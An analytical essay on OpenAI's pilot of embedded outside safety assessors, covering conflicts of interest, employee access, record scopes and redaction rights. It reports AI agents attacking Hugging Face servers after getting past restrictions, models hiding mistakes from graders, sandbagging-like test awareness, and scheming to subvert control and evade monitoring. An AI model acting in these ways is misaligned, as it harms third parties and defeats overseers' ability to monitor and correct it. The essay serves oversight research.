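- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR, and received credit for work on a METR report in May 2026 that evaluated OpenAI. The report's checklist didn't mention his former job.
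- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

None of this shows that anybody distorted a result. In the first case Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator could take to cover all three cases. But a checklist is most useful for evaluators who are less conscientious, or who don't think an old job matters. Adding questions about the past four years and about current job talks would take almost no effort.

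The standard is also weaker on competitors than on the company under assessment. It bars the assessed company from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a rival from having it. The evaluator only has to disclose any equity the rival holds in it. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the policy of two American heart associations, which treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. If Goodfire reported under AEF-1, it would have to disclose any stake Anthropic still held, but could then proceed with the assessment.

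OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include disclosure, which tells readers about a conflict of interest, and a cooling-off period, which tries to prevent one. How much a cooling-off period helps depends on which employers it rules out. GovAI suggests one to protect the company's secrets, which it does if it stops an assessor from joining a rival such as Anthropic. Stopping her from joining OpenAI protects the assessment, because she can't treat her time inside as a long job interview. A company has an obvious commercial reason to keep assessors from joining rivals, so critics should pay more attention to whether they are barred from joining OpenAI itself.

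People do move from assessors to AI companies. Balesni went from Apollo to OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, who was fired with him, had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. There is no reason to think that either went easy on the company beforehand. The field is small, and AI companies employ many of the people who understand their systems, so a very long ban on joining them could put good researchers off becoming assessors. A ban of about a year after an assessment ends seems a reasonable compromise, with a duty to report any job talks immediately.

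### What happened when pollution auditors stopped depending on their clients

Advocates of AI auditing often look to older industries. GovAI credits Brundage (2026), among other papers, with suggesting that frontier AI could learn from fields where on-site review is common. The best evidence on selecting and paying auditors comes from a study of factories in western India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

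The state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a private firm audit their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect the plant to hire someone else. Economists worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 to have auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

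Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in a chimney's smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the biggest polluters made the largest cuts. The economists also found that the same audit firms reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so the old results weren't simply due to a few bad firms.

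This is strong evidence that honest reporting depends on whom an auditor needs to please. OpenAI's pilot is similar in one important respect, because the assessed company decides whether the assessor comes back. Transluce has removed the fee, but it still depends on OpenAI to be invited back. For a research group, access to unreleased models may be worth more than a fee, because only OpenAI can provide it.

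Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The auditors in Gujarat competed mainly to sell a certificate that a regulator would accept, and a reputation for toughness would have driven customers away. METR and Apollo need researchers and donors to believe them, so a reputation for softness would hurt them. The new system in Gujarat also combined random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot, and they are hard to copy in AI assessments. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring how likely a model is to deceive its developers.

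Random assignment would be awkward for AI as well. Gujarat had many firms that could do roughly the same job, but Goodfire and METR do quite different jobs, so a lottery might send interpretability researchers to review an incident log. It would be more practical for an outside body to choose among the qualified organisations for each task and pay them from a pool funded by all the AI companies. OpenAI could still run security checks, but would no longer decide who gets the next contract.

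### The rules for financial auditors

American companies pay their own financial auditors, which seems to help OpenAI's case, but the United States regulates this arrangement and adopted many of the rules after the Enron scandal. In 2000 Enron, an energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its books and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after a huge accounting fraud, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

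Under that law, a committee of a listed company's independent board members, not its executives, appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. The auditor may not keep the company's books, run its internal audit or sell it several other services, because it could end up checking its own work. The partners who lead and review an audit must rotate off after five years. If someone who worked on the audit becomes the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer within a year, the audit firm is disqualified. Separate rules forbid auditors from owning the client's shares or taking fees that depend on the result. Professional ethics rules require an audit team member who is discussing a job with the client to tell her firm and leave the audit, which is stricter than what happened in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

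OpenAI already meets the rule on fees, by its own account of earlier testing. Goodfire will help debug the training runs it studies, so its role would fit badly with the ban on other services if anyone relied on it for an independent verdict. Apollo has a milder version of the problem, because it worked with OpenAI to test training against scheming and will now judge whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert control. Testing a method is different from designing it, but a critic could fairly ask whether an assessor without that history should check this part.

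The easiest rule to borrow is that managers whose work is under review should not choose the assessors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will already receive Transluce's unredacted findings, could select the assessors and decide disputes over their staff instead. This would be a smaller step than having a government appoint the evaluators, and OpenAI could take it without a new law. The committee is still part of OpenAI, so this would reduce the conflict of interest without removing it.

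Financial rules also make it harder to get rid of an auditor quietly. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements, and the departing auditor states whether it accepts that description. OpenAI could adopt the same practice for assessors it drops or declines to renew. A more basic difference is that the law requires listed companies to have an audit, so a company that dismisses its auditor has to find another, whereas OpenAI could let the pilot end.

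## Which employees the assessors may question

Assessors who have passed OpenAI's vetting and work in its offices are still subject to its rules about which employees they may question and how much of the answers they may publish.

### The approved-employee list

Apollo Research says its own team may discuss its work with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the team, the team must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. The team can also ask to speak to someone who isn't on the list.

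Apollo Research can therefore still question an unlisted employee if OpenAI agrees, but somebody at the company will know about the conversation before it happens.

Some of the assessors don't seem to be able to talk to employees at all. Von Arx thought two could, but NPR doesn't say which. Apollo Research is clearly one, since OpenAI promised it "researchers who can provide context", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Goodfire is probably the other, because it could hardly help OpenAI's researchers debug a training run without talking to them. For METR's alignment assessment, OpenAI lists access only to checkpoints, records of what the models did in training and testing, and monitoring records. The access terms Transluce has published cover models, evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents, but not interviews.

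Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises and have a point of contact there, but a contact who arranges permissions can't replace the engineer who wrote an evaluation. That engineer could probably tell them in five minutes which tests her team trusts and which it runs out of habit, and she may never have written that down.

The choice of employees also affects what the assessors hear. In its announcement, OpenAI offers discussions with "the researchers and engineers responsible for the work". They know the most about the work, so an assessor should start with them, but they also made many of the decisions she is there to question. If she asks only the people who designed a training run whether it rewarded models for subverting control, she may get honest answers that all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

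There are good reasons to have a list. Employees know secrets that have nothing to do with the assessment, and interviews take up their time. GovAI suggests that companies appoint liaisons to coordinate a review, partly to reduce this burden, and a list of people who have agreed to be available serves the same purpose. A list also gives the people on it clear permission to talk, which matters because OpenAI recently fired someone who says he lost his job over how he talked to METR.

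These arguments support having a list of employees whom assessors can approach without asking. They give OpenAI less reason to know about every serious conversation that an unlisted employee starts. The company could instead tell all its staff which subjects are off limits and let them discuss the rest.

### How attestation works

Apollo Research can't freely publish what it learns in employee conversations that OpenAI has allowed. In a thread that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says it must either establish the finding independently or get a formal attestation from OpenAI, a statement confirming the information. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

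A careful investigator wouldn't want to present one person's recollection as fact, because the employee might have misunderstood what she saw or left the project before her colleagues fixed the problem. Attestation can also strengthen evidence. If an engineer mentions informally that two people review the monitors' alerts at weekends, a formal confirmation provides a statement that assessors can cite and that the company can't easily retract.

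The arrangement works much less well when an employee has information that is damaging to OpenAI, because OpenAI decides whether readers hear from that employee. Apollo can work around a refusal only if it has other evidence, much of which OpenAI also controls.

Financial auditors similarly collect a signed letter in which a company's executives confirm, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant records. Under American auditing standards, this letter adds to the other evidence but can't replace it. An auditor can use what a warehouse clerk told her without asking the executives to confirm it. If the executives refuse to sign the letter, she can't give the accounts a clean opinion. By contrast, a refusal by OpenAI keeps the employee's information out of the report unless Apollo can prove it some other way, and the only certain consequence for the company is that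 Apollo may mention the refusal.

How much a refusal would hurt OpenAI depends on how specifically Apollo can describe it. Few readers would notice a statement that OpenAI had declined one attestation about internal testing. A statement that OpenAI had declined to confirm whether it ran a particular test would almost reveal the answer, and OpenAI could argue that the statement was itself information from an employee. The company might also dispute Apollo's account, and readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence. When Apollo complained in December about the scope of the pilot, OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

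### An example: a skipped safety test

Suppose an OpenAI engineer who isn't on the list knows that her team skipped a safety test. Before colleagues began using a new model, the team was supposed to check whether the model tries to evade monitoring, but the team was a week behind schedule. She decides to tell Apollo Research. Apollo is assessing four claims, one of which is that strong evaluations don't elicit subversion, so the skipped test is relevant.

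If an employee stops an Apollo researcher in a corridor and says she is worried about a test, he has to interrupt her and explain that he must involve OpenAI before they discuss it. The fairest time to interrupt would be before she says which test she means.

If she lets him go ahead, OpenAI may learn that someone on her team wants to talk to the people investigating the team's model, and her manager could probably guess why. She may prefer to drop the matter. She could also report it through OpenAI's internal channels or to a government agency, but Apollo might then never hear about it.

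Even if she drops the matter, the researcher has learned that some test is worth a closer look. He can ask for the model's test results and ask people on the list general questions. This is a benefit of working in the building, because nobody would have stopped him in a corridor if he had been testing the model from his own office.

Now suppose she continues and OpenAI allows the conversation. Apollo has her account but can't publish it yet, so it looks for records. If it finds no result for the test, her account could be right, but OpenAI might also have run the test and left the result out of what it shared. Dated logs showing that staff used the model for a month before anyone ran the test would settle the question. A second engineer's account wouldn't be enough, since it would also come from an employee discussion. If Apollo has the right checkpoint, it could run the test itself. That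 would show whether the model tries to evade monitoring, which matters more for safety, but not whether OpenAI skipped the test.

If the records are inconclusive, Apollo has to ask for an attestation. The table gives the possible outcomes.

| What happens | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| The engineer withdraws when she learns that OpenAI must be involved | Nothing about the test unless Apollo discovers the gap itself, though Apollo could describe the contact rule as a limit on its work |
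| OpenAI refuses to let her talk to Apollo | Probably that Apollo asked for an interview and didn't get it, and how this affected its conclusions |
| Records prove that the team skipped the test | The finding and the evidence for it, apart from anything that OpenAI redacts |
| OpenAI attests to what she said | That OpenAI confirms it didn't run the test before staff began using the model |
| OpenAI declines to attest, and the records prove nothing | That OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer reported |

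The last outcome is the most troubling, because readers would know that something was missing but not that it was a safety test. Apollo might still be able to say that it couldn't confirm the claim about evaluations, and attentive readers would draw their own conclusions. Refusing would also be risky for OpenAI, because the engineer might later go to a regulator, and the company would then have to explain why it hadn't confirmed something it knew to be true.

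### What assessors could learn from staff

The Hugging Face incident supports Von Arx's point about blind spots. The employees who noticed the agents' message board in May didn't see it as a danger, but one of them might have mentioned it to an outsider as a curiosity. An assessor is much more likely to hear such a remark at lunch than in an interview with an employee she has to request by name.

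OpenAI replied that assessors can ask for people who aren't on the list. This reply is better than it first sounds, because an assessor can end each interview by asking whom else to see, and then request those people. Journalists and auditors find many of their best sources this way. If OpenAI agrees to most requests within a day or two, Apollo could talk to a lot of people in four months. The method works less well for a shorter assessment, or if OpenAI negotiates over each request.

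But OpenAI's reply doesn't help an employee who wants to speak without her managers knowing. This loss of confidentiality seems to me a more serious problem with the list than the one critics tend to raise, which is that it limits how many people an assessor can meet. OpenAI could add hundreds of names and employees still couldn't speak confidentially.

The rule is different at American nuclear plants, where federal regulations allow Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors to consult workers privately. During an inspection, any worker may also privately tell an inspector about a condition that she believes may have caused a violation. The comparison isn't exact, since the inspectors have legal authority and Apollo Research is there by agreement. But the government allows these private conversations even though nuclear plants also have secrets to protect, including some that matter to national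 security.

OpenAI could offer something similar without giving up the list. GovAI names questionnaires as one way evaluators could gather information from staff. An assessor could send an anonymous questionnaire to everyone who works on safety, asking which tests they distrust and what they would investigate first. The assessor would still need to check the answers, but managers would not know who had written them.

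### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI introduced these rules about six weeks after news emerged that it had fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Journal's story was about the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

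A week later the three published a four-page letter. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch. They denied telling The Information about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors.

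OpenAI answered on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as adding that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose what each researcher had done.

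The three give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR". "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI models' reasoning comprehensible. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

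Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't completed her request to remove that access. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 commentary by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, she says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

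### Whether METR was the reason

The evidence for a link to METR is mainly Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him. Balesni's account partly supports it, although he refers to outside safety organisations in general. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, but in the statements reported so far it also hasn't specifically denied that Korbak's communication with METR was the issue. A denial that it fired people for raising safety concerns does not cover that communication.

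Both sides could be telling the truth. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and OpenAI may have concluded that he gave it something he wasn't authorised to share. If so, the dispute is about the limits of his authority, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing what he shared and what his instructions were. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel records, but its silence leaves Korbak's account as the only detailed one.

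Koch and his co-authors argue more sharply that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. This would be a serious charge if the information was the kind OpenAI had promised to share. But a company can welcome METR and still object when an employee gives METR a document without permission. The charge also doesn't fit Wang, whose own account doesn't involve an evaluator.

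The letter warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI didn't end the work, and by mid-November it had announced plans for two more assessments with METR. This is some evidence that it wasn't trying to get rid of METR.

The warning about access has held up better. Mowshowitz writes that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions of the pilot unacceptable. Korbak's demand for employee-level access is especially convincing for conversations with staff, because OpenAI's own employees can ask a colleague in another team about a strange result, in person or on Slack, without telling the company each time.

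### Whether employees would still speak up

The letter says that the way OpenAI communicated the firings has made colleagues "afraid to speak". Its writers had worked with these people and may well have heard this from them. But they were also defending their own reputations, and a few messages from frightened colleagues wouldn't show that most of the staff felt the same.

Research on other workplaces makes the fear plausible. In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, for example as troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. Employees may therefore stay quiet even if they don't expect to lose their jobs.

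People who expose wrongdoing often suffer for it. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, and auditors about 10%. Among the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. What employees know is therefore useful to an outside reviewer, but they have reason to hesitate before sharing it.

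Neither study looked at conversations with AI assessors. Most of these will concern more routine matters, such as how a test works or where a log is stored, and I expect listed employees to answer without much worry. OpenAI's safety researchers are also in demand elsewhere, so dismissal is less frightening for them than for most workers. The firings are more likely to deter someone like the engineer in the example, who has bad news and no clear permission to share it. She could be deterred even if she doubts parts of Korbak's story, because talking to METR was part of his job and she can't tell what he did wrong.

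OpenAI has other protections for employees who raise concerns. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect them from retaliation if they act in good faith. In the accompanying announcement in January, OpenAI (2026) said that employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. They can also use an anonymous "Integrity Line", which OpenAI set up in 2024. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier AI company at a time when Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hadn't published theirs.

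But this protection mostly covers reports to people other than the assessors. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues go to the board's audit committee. The announcement doesn't mention outside assessors, and confidentiality agreements still forbid employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also doesn't cover reports to an assessor from Apollo Research. It protects employees who work on the most serious AI risks when they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate.

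The engineer would therefore be safer reporting the skipped test to the state of California than to the assessors OpenAI has invited into its building. OpenAI could change this by extending its ban on retaliation to good-faith conversations with the assessors, and by telling staff in writing what they may not discuss. Neither change would require giving the assessors access to more files.

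## Which models, systems and records the assessors can see

OpenAI also limits which models, systems and files the assessors can access. Each of the four organisations has its own scope, the set of questions, models and records its agreement lets it examine.

### The four scopes

The table gives the scopes as OpenAI describes them, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, with details from the announcements by Apollo Research and Transluce.

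| Assessor | Question | Models and checkpoints | Data and records | Team and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms? | Selected public and unreleased models, and checkpoints from training | Relevant training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Six people for four months |
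| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways that its tests and monitors missed? | Relevant checkpoints from that run | Transcripts from training and evaluations, and records from misalignment monitoring | A first phase on this run alone |
| Goodfire | Can analysis of model internals help OpenAI to monitor, debug and align its training runs? | Models in training, which Goodfire studies on its own platform | Model internals | Interpretability researchers in a continuing collaboration |
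| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought | Selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents | Embedded staff for six weeks from early December |

METR also expects to assess OpenAI's monitoring in a separate exercise.

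The pilot gives assessors more access than OpenAI usually gave outside testers before. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that by default it gave them models "intended to be public or production-ready", and that it gave more access only when an evaluation required it. Most of the pilot's work starts with unreleased models and training checkpoints.

Apollo Research has the broadest question. OpenAI wants it to test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control, that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out almost the same list six weeks before the pilot. It added that a developer must be able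 to make all four claims confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely.

The fourth claim has become weaker since October, when Apollo wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected". In the pilot, the reasoning only has to be detectable, meaning that a monitor could read it and recognise the problem. Detecting it also requires that the monitor is running and someone acts on the alert. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the weaker claim could have been true throughout that incident. Apollo's own announcement also uses the weaker word, so the change may just be loose drafting, but the October version would still be worth testing.

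### How OpenAI and the assessors settle a scope

OpenAI and each assessor first agree on a question, then on the materials needed to answer it. Apollo will work in two stages, and the table lists the materials OpenAI has promised for the first. Transluce can ask for more materials during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to provide them.

Listing the material in advance works quite well when everybody knows what the question involves. Transluce will review a set of evaluations, so it needs the evaluations, the models they test and the transcripts they produced. A list works less well for an open-ended search, because the most useful record may be one that nobody had a reason to include. Transluce also has little time to find what is missing, since its six weeks include Christmas and New Year.

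OpenAI also lets Transluce's staff run some of their own tools and evaluations on the available models, and it has promised Apollo the tools and computing power for independent tests. This matters because an assessor limited to OpenAI's software would tend to find the kinds of problem OpenAI already knows how to look for.

According to GovAI, a company would want assessors to work in its offices because it can safely show them more there. It can apply stronger physical security on site than it could to someone logging in from elsewhere. Working on site also helps assessors pick up context and follow up unexpected results.

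### The missing Slack messages

No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, as Von Arx told NPR. Training records and evaluation reports usually contain what a team decided to write down, while Slack messages may show that an engineer doubted a result or that an alert went unread over a weekend. If someone at OpenAI posted a puzzled comment about the agents' message board in May, it would probably be in Slack.

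The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how important such messages can be. In 2016 the aircraft's chief technical pilot told a colleague by instant message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about its flight-control software. The American aviation regulator did not see the message until October 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. A jury later acquitted the pilot of fraud, though many people had read the message as a confession. It still pointed to a problem that the regulator would have wanted to ask about years earlier.

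OpenAI has reasonable grounds for not opening all of Slack to the assessors. A company's messages include legal advice, medical news, complaints about managers and plans for unrelated products. Employees who knew outsiders were reading might also write less or move frank conversations to private apps, which would make OpenAI's own safety work harder. Even GovAI mentions messaging channels as a way to talk to staff, while its examples of documents to read are assessment results, agent logs and incident reports. Its principle of equal access would presumably cover any channel that a comparable employee can read, but GovAI doesn't say so explicitly.

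As a compromise, OpenAI could let METR search the channels where staff discussed the selected training run, limited to the dates of that run and with legally privileged material removed. For an incident, it could hand over the responders' conversations. Both steps would show assessors how people reacted when something went wrong, without giving them everyone's messages.

### METR's freedom inside one training run

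OpenAI and METR agreed on one reinforcement learning run for METR's assessment, and METR directs the search within that run.

METR can search the transcripts without asking OpenAI to approve each search. This is valuable because serious misbehaviour is probably rare, so a random sample can easily miss it. If METR read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found nothing wrong, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. But if the run had produced ten million transcripts, nearly 10,000 could still contain serious misbehaviour. A skilled investigator does much better by looking where trouble is likely, such as in tasks where a model suddenly scored well for no obvious reason.

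Choosing the largest run also appears to make the test hard, because that is where a company has pushed its training furthest. A company looking for an easy pass would have offered a smaller run.

However, METR can't investigate a problem beyond the selected run. It might find, for example, that a model had learned to hide its mistakes from a grader (the system that scores its answers). Checking whether an earlier run had taught the same habit, and whether the model still behaved that way when OpenAI's staff used it, may require records outside the agreed scope. The selected run may also be better than average, because the staff had a reason to take extra care over it if it was still under way when OpenAI chose it. Unannounced assessments timed by the evaluator, which GovAI lists among the possible designs, would reduce that risk.

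### How a true finding can mislead

An assessor can report accurately on everything it saw and still leave the public with the wrong impression. Before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, auditors had inspected at least two of its garment factories under a European labour-standards scheme. The scheme's organisers said afterwards that its audits did not cover the building's structure. Such an audit could be accurate about working hours, but a buyer who heard only that the factory had passed would not know that the audit hadn't covered the risk of collapse.

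The clearest example in AI is Apollo Research's own assessment of a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*. Apollo had three days and could see the model's chain of thought on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples Astra also wrote that it might be in a test, and this awareness may make a model behave better than usual. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

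The pilot should help with this problem, partly because Apollo will have four months. Records of models' work for OpenAI's staff are also much less likely to show a model behaving differently because it is being tested. That makes the third claim, about internal use, especially important.

Alex Meinke complained that in the pilot OpenAI had interpreted "the full scope of our assessment" as one part of one model's training, Faisal reports. On that reading, Apollo could test only the first of its four claims, and only for that part of training. A finding of no problems might not hold for the rest of the same run. Earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for.

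OpenAI disputes Meinke's account. Apollo may have mistaken a description of the first stage for one of the whole project, but the phrase "full scope" makes this less plausible, and Apollo's head of research would presumably know about a second stage. If OpenAI intends to provide records of internal use in that stage, publishing a list of them could settle much of the argument.

Researchers at Nightingale, the group Von Arx founded, said the limited access could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive result, according to EconoTimes. The same article reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In September, Apollo had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access or resources.

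Nightingale's point is right about reassuring results. To show that models have never attempted subversion, an assessor would need something close to the complete record, however carefully it had studied one part of training. A clean report is therefore weaker evidence when its scope is narrower. The point applies less to alarming results, because a single clear attempt would refute the claim that there had been none, however little else Apollo had seen. Faisal's summary of what safety groups think, that the access is too thin to judge anything, therefore goes too far.

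### OpenAI's reasons for the limits

Lama Ahmad's full defence is that OpenAI is opening the tools and models that are "the most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims". She is defending the relevance of the access as well as its depth. Outsiders will read the raw reasoning of a model that the public has never used, so the depth is hard to deny. But the relevance depends on which claims count as key, and OpenAI has a large say in that. It would be natural for a company to pick claims about problems it already understands.

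A narrow assessment can still be very useful if the assessors have the right materials. External reviewers of OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss worked from the company's records for several weeks. OpenAI says their comments changed how it estimated the worst someone could do by retraining the models for harmful purposes. It also says it published which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Transluce's review of alignment evaluations is a similar task and could be just as useful, even without access to Slack messages.

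Security is a better reason to limit assessors' access than critics sometimes acknowledge. In early December EconoTimes cited a Financial Times report that systems at Anthropic and OpenAI were highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. Every extra person with wide access gives such hackers another account to steal or another person to deceive. Assessors who learn a training method will also still know it after they leave.

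The secure workspace already deals with much of the security risk. If assessors read files on OpenAI's devices, in OpenAI's building, and can't take copies away, letting them read one more incident log adds little risk of theft. Security is mostly a reason to control how assessors read a record, and justifies withholding it altogether only when what they remember could do real damage.

OpenAI's limits don't follow that distinction very closely. The materials it says it may share include source code and training data, which would be valuable to a competitor. It withholds the messages in which employees discussed a safety alert, though these would be worth much less to a competitor and would be more useful for checking whether the company handles alerts properly. Privacy may explain why OpenAI withholds them, but trade secrets can't fully explain it.

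### What six days at OpenAI could establish

The best evidence of how these limits affect an assessment comes from the six-day investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 into the Hugging Face attack. The contributors to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked as a contractor for Redwood Research. They published it on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

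The team could study what the agents had written and done, but it couldn't query the model or directly access infrastructure data. It also relied on error-prone AI agents for much of the reading. These limits weaken some conclusions much more than others.

Lack of access to the model most weakens conclusions about what caused its behaviour. An investigator who can query the model can recreate the situation and change one thing at a time, such as removing the message board or telling the model that the server belongs to a real company, to see whether it still attacks. Without the model, she has to infer its motives from the reasoning it wrote down at the time. That reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out what caused the behaviour, and it can't show how the model would act in a slightly different case. A developer would want this information when deciding whether to retrain the model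 or just repair the sandbox.

The lack of direct access to infrastructure data, such as network and access logs, also weakens conclusions about the extent of the attack. An investigator could use this data to check the agents' transcripts against an independent record. If a log showed a connection that appeared in no transcript, she would know that something was missing. Without it, she depends on OpenAI for assurance that the material is complete. She can say confidently that the agents broke into a particular server if the transcript shows it, but she can't be nearly as sure that they broke into nothing else.

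Relying on AI readers causes a similar problem with counting. People can check the passages an AI reader flags, so the examples in a report can be reliable even if the AI makes mistakes, but they can't easily check for passages it missed. An estimate of how often the agents discussed getting caught, or a statement that they never discussed it, would therefore be much less reliable than a single quotation.

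The visit still gave the public an account of the incident from people who didn't work for OpenAI, and it gave OpenAI a fairly precise idea of what the next assessors would need. The pilot meets some of those needs. Apollo and Transluce can run tests on the models they study, METR can sample checkpoints, and Apollo has four months instead of six days.

The pilot covers infrastructure less thoroughly. All four organisations will work on alignment in some form, and METR and Apollo will also look at monitoring. None will focus mainly on the security controls and permissions that restrict internal agents, although GovAI recommended examining these and OpenAI itself asked for tests of them in September, as Constantin reported. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had got past such restrictions. If other agents do the same this winter, METR or Apollo might notice it in a transcript, but no assessor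 will have been assigned to check the restrictions themselves.

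## What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can read drafts by Transluce and Apollo Research before publication and request removals. It can leave a conclusion in place but remove so much of the evidence that readers can't check it. The review isn't a veto over most findings, although some coverage has called it one.

### From draft to public report

Transluce writes its own report and decides its conclusions. OpenAI receives the text before release and can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". If the redactions meaningfully affect the conclusions, Transluce can say so in public.

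"Non-public information" is a broad term. Outsiders work in a company's offices to see things that aren't public, so nearly every number in Transluce's draft could qualify, from the size of an evaluation to how often a model deceived someone in it. It is also unclear whether Transluce could refuse a request. It describes OpenAI's right as a right to ask, but it also warns that redactions could limit how much evidence it shares, and it would have little reason to give that warning if it were free to refuse.

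Apollo Research has a more protective clause. In the thread that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Explaining the effect on readers is useful because an assessor who has seen everything may be quite sure of a conclusion that readers cannot judge. Transluce mentions only effects on its own conclusions.

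The word "simply" limits Apollo's protection. If a finding is both confidential and embarrassing, OpenAI could cite confidentiality when asking Apollo to remove the evidence, whatever its real motive. The clause should still stop OpenAI from deleting a plain statement that training rewarded bad behaviour, if the statement reveals nothing else.

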